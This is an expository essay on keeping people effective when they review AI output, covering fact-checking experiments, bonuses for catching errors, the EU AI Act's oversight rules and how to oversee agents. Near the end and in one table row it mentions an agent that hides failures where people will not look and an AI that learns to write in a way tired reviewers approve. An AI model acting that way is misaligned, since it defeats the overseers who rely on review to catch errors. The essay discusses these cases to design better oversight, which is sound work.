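| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
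| People, with exact probabilities | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its individual probabilities | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with exact probabilities | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.)

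When people decided every case, hiding the AI's probabilities from them lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. When they decided only the uncertain cases, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. So an employer who lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about can hide its probabilities from the people reviewing the rest with almost no loss of accuracy. This division of work also saved more than half of the human time.

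The experiment also gives a good estimate of how much AI advice reduces effort. When people judged every statement themselves, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the time they took by about 8%. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and clicked a search link for 37% instead of 42%. People cut back most when the AI was confident. They spent 7 seconds less on statements to which it gave a probability above 75%, but only 1 second less on those between 25% and 75%.

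Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this loss of effort made people's own information about a statement only 0.1 percentage points less accurate overall, though 2.7 points less accurate when the AI rated the statement as probably false. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. People were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false, and correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points.

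Giving reviewers only doubtful cases should also weaken their belief that checking adds nothing, because the AI is close to guessing in those cases. The researchers did not ask about this belief. The published averages imply that people spent about 44 seconds on each statement they received under the best design. This is roughly the same as when they judged every statement, so there is no sign that they tried harder.

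The danger is that nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. If it automatically accepts every statement it rates 81% likely to be true, it also accepts the 19% that are false. The cutoffs above also treat every mistake as equally harmful, which would be wrong for cancer screening. The method can accommodate other goals, but the employer has to choose them. It would also be sensible to send people a random sample of the confident cases to check whether the AI's probabilities are still accurate.

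### Paying for catches

A bonus for each error caught gives reviewers a reason to check even if they expect to find few errors. As Bastani and Cachon's model implies, rewards that depend on the AI's own errors become harder to use as those errors become rarer. Seeded errors avoid this problem. If 2% of items contain one, the reviewer in the earlier illustration needs a bonus of $31.25 per catch, however good the AI becomes, and earns it about once every 63 items.

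The employer also has to charge for false alarms, or reviewers will flag everything. Suppose a catch earns *b*, a false alarm costs *f*, and the reviewer thinks the item is wrong with probability *p*. Objecting pays if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, which means that

*p* > *f* / (*b* + *f*).

If reviewers earn $30 for each error they catch and pay $2 for each false alarm, they should object whenever they think the chance of an error is above about 6%. That threshold is right if a missed error does 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

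There seems to be no field test of such a bonus with people who review AI output. The nearest evidence is mixed. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to radiologists reading chest X-rays, but a bonus for good messages made volunteers write for longer. The fact-checkers earned 35 cents for each correct answer under every design, so we can't tell from their results whether the payment had any effect.

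Mitchell and colleagues recommend both rewarding good oversight and removing targets that reward volume. Removing the targets should probably come first, because a moderator who could lose the job for being slow will not take extra time on a check to earn an occasional $30 reward.

### Showing reviewers what their work changed

Feedback on results could help reviewers who think their work is ignored. The idea came up in four workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They asked a total of 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had graded students' work to design their own oversight tools.

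Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, and were told that university rules required a person to do this. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they later called inefficient. Some felt useless, bored or tired, though part of their frustration may have come from having only about 15 seconds per answer.

One participant instead looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another wanted to start with the grades the AI was least sure about, "where they need me most". Both cases fit the collective effort model, since each person was looking for work where their effort could change a result they cared about.

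The groups then made paper models of a better interface. Some left out the "accept" button for individual answers because the button pulled them back into grading everything. One group added a board for sharing strange answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues drew on such ideas and research on job design to write twelve points for designers to consider. These include giving overseers varied work, a clear role and feedback on what their interventions changed. An interface could show, for example, how many students passed because someone corrected the AI.

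The workshops were too small to show how common the complaints are, and nobody has tested whether these interfaces help people catch more errors. Chandler and Kapelner's results suggest some caution, because telling labelers that their work would help cancer research led them to do more work but did not clearly make it more accurate.

Honest feedback can also discourage reviewers. A moderator may learn that supervisors overturn most objections, in which case the employer needs to take objections more seriously. Another may learn that a month of checking changed two decisions, which may mean that the employer should shrink the job.

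### Rotating tasks

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or having them alternate between doing the same task with and without AI. They also recommend enforced breaks and sharing long jobs among several people. Rotation could relieve boredom, and regular work without AI should help people keep the skills they need to spot its mistakes.

No trial seems to have tested rotation among reviewers of AI output. Evidence on fatigue suggests its benefit will vary. Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's experiments, but English breast screeners, who could rest when they liked, kept finding cancers throughout long sessions. Enforced breaks may therefore be more useful to moderators who cannot control their pace.

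Rotation requires training time, and people working without AI will usually be slower. The employer should also let people finish one task before giving them another, because handling several tasks at once made people neglect reliable automation in earlier research. Rotation does not help a reviewer who believes that supervisors ignore every objection, because changing jobs does not change how supervisors respond.

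### Being truthful about job prospects

Telling reviewers that AI will not replace them, when this is true, should remove a distraction and a reason to look for other work. If it is false, reviewers will find out when the first layoffs come and will have less reason to believe anything else the company tells them, including that their objections count.

Honesty about upcoming job losses can also weaken reviewers' incentive to work carefully. Using the earlier illustration's numbers, a moderator in the last month of a job would save $300 worth of effort by slacking, with a 5% chance of losing $1,000, or an average loss of $50. A $5,000 payment for finishing the contract in good standing would be just enough to make careful work worthwhile. If seeded errors raised the monthly chance of catching a careless moderator from 5% to 25%, a $200 payment would be enough. The company would need to seed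 enough errors to judge each moderator fairly.

This remedy is also untested. In surveys, people report feeling less secure where the organization communicates little, but this is only a correlation, and the surveys did not measure how many errors people catch.

### Proposals for people who oversee agents

Many of Mitchell and colleagues' other ideas concern people who approve an agent's actions while it works. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiments.

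| Proposal | How it might help | Whether anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors, and give people a break or retraining when they miss them | Shows when attention is failing | Partly: known targets improved detection in laboratory searches, but breaks triggered by a miss seem untested |
| Ask reviewers at important moments what evidence would change their minds | Interrupts automatic approval | Based on research on other AI tools, not on agents |
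| Let the agent finish a unit of work, then show all its changes together | Reduces interruptions and shows related actions in context | No test reported |
| Keep people who benefit from an approval from giving it | Removes a reason to approve bad work | No test reported |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | Identifies people who have stopped looking | New idea, untested |
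| Track whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | Shows whether the agent is adapting to weak review | New idea, untested |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to score well on it. They want employers to combine several of these methods. That is reasonable if a company is in a hurry, but a company that introduces six changes at once won't learn which of them worked.

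### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

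The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

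These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Most content moderation and programming tools fall outside the high-risk category.

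Faas and colleagues describe four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job well. Article 14 deals mainly with the first two, so a radiologist could have every power it requires and still think the check is pointless.

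### When a required check makes matters worse

The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people are often unable to do the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies give governments a reason to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human check instead of fixing the underlying problem.

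If Green is right, weak review can be worse than no review. Suppose an agency would reject an algorithm with a 10% error rate but accepts it because a caseworker will review every decision. If the caseworker catches only a fifth of the errors, the agency has accepted an 8% error rate it might have rejected had it known. The caseworker may also be blamed for the remaining errors. Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of control" for this situation, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

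An employer can find out whether a check works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for instance, whether overseers have had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and record whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Researchers could also compare different designs, as the fact-checking experiment did.

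A checklist takes few resources, but a team could pass it and still miss most errors. Experiments give better evidence, but they need specialists, their results may not carry over to other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as the AI and the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

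Testing meets Green's objection only if a bad result has consequences. An agency that responds to every failed test with another training course is still using the human check to justify the algorithm. It has to be willing to withdraw the algorithm, or to admit that the human check does nothing and judge the algorithm without it.

### Removing a check that adds nothing

Sometimes people should stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced the older AI. With web search, Sol alone was right about 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best design would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over letting Sol decide everything.

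Even that small gain is uncertain, because the prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol as they did to the older AI. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that sample is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and some of the corrections people made would have been mistakes.

A useless check wastes money, adds false alarms, bores the reviewers and misleads everyone who relies on it. Removing it would at least force the company to decide whether it trusts the AI.

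Keeping a person in the process for accountability achieves little if that person can only approve. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people took over from a self-flying delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI let each person choose from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. Those with one option made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and these people felt less responsible for it than the others. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

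Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight where the reviewer has no meaningful choice. A company that removes such a reviewer can still name a manager who answers for the system and let people it harms appeal to someone who can reverse its decisions. That would probably provide more accountability than a reviewer who routinely approves whatever the system produces.

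Rare, severe failures are a stronger reason for caution. If experts examine 5,000 decisions and find no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 600 disasters in a million decisions. Average accuracy is almost useless for estimating how often such rare failures occur. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 causes $1 million of harm and a bored reviewer would catch only a tenth of these cases. Checking would still prevent an average of $1 of harm per decision, twice its cost in the earlier illustration.

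But having a person read everything may not be the best protection against such failures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many outputs and change the system. A company could stop checking each routine item and spend some of the savings on systemic oversight, with experts examining random samples and anything unusual. It could test this by removing the routine check from a random share of items, then having experts compare the errors left in the checked and unchecked items.

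### Training data, code and agent actions

Poor review of training data can do lasting damage because the next model learns from that data. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve confident, easily skimmed answers, and training on those approvals makes the AI produce more such answers. Labs should therefore have a second person label a random sample without seeing the AI's suggestion or the first person's answer. Labelers can still work mostly on items where the AI is unsure, as long as the sample includes some of its confident answers. They also need to know that someone will score their accuracy, even when several people label each item.

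For code, automated tests can check whatever doesn't need human judgment. People can then spend their time on the changes that could do the most damage, and read those changes before they see an AI reviewer's comments. The person approving a change should not be the one who has promised to deliver it by a deadline. Overload seems to explain more of the decline in code review than perceived redundancy does, so a lab should first make sure its reviewers have enough time. Otherwise it could put a lot of effort into motivating people who already want to read more carefully but don't have time.

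Agents ask for so many approvals that the best way to keep people checking may be to ask for fewer. A lab can let an agent take easily reversible actions and review them later in batches, while requiring advance approval for deleting data, spending money or sending information outside the company. The person approving should see alternatives alongside the action the agent recommends, and should be able to check the agent's summary against the raw record of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could hide its failures there. The lab should therefore choose at random which routine actions people examine, and hide the selection from the agent.
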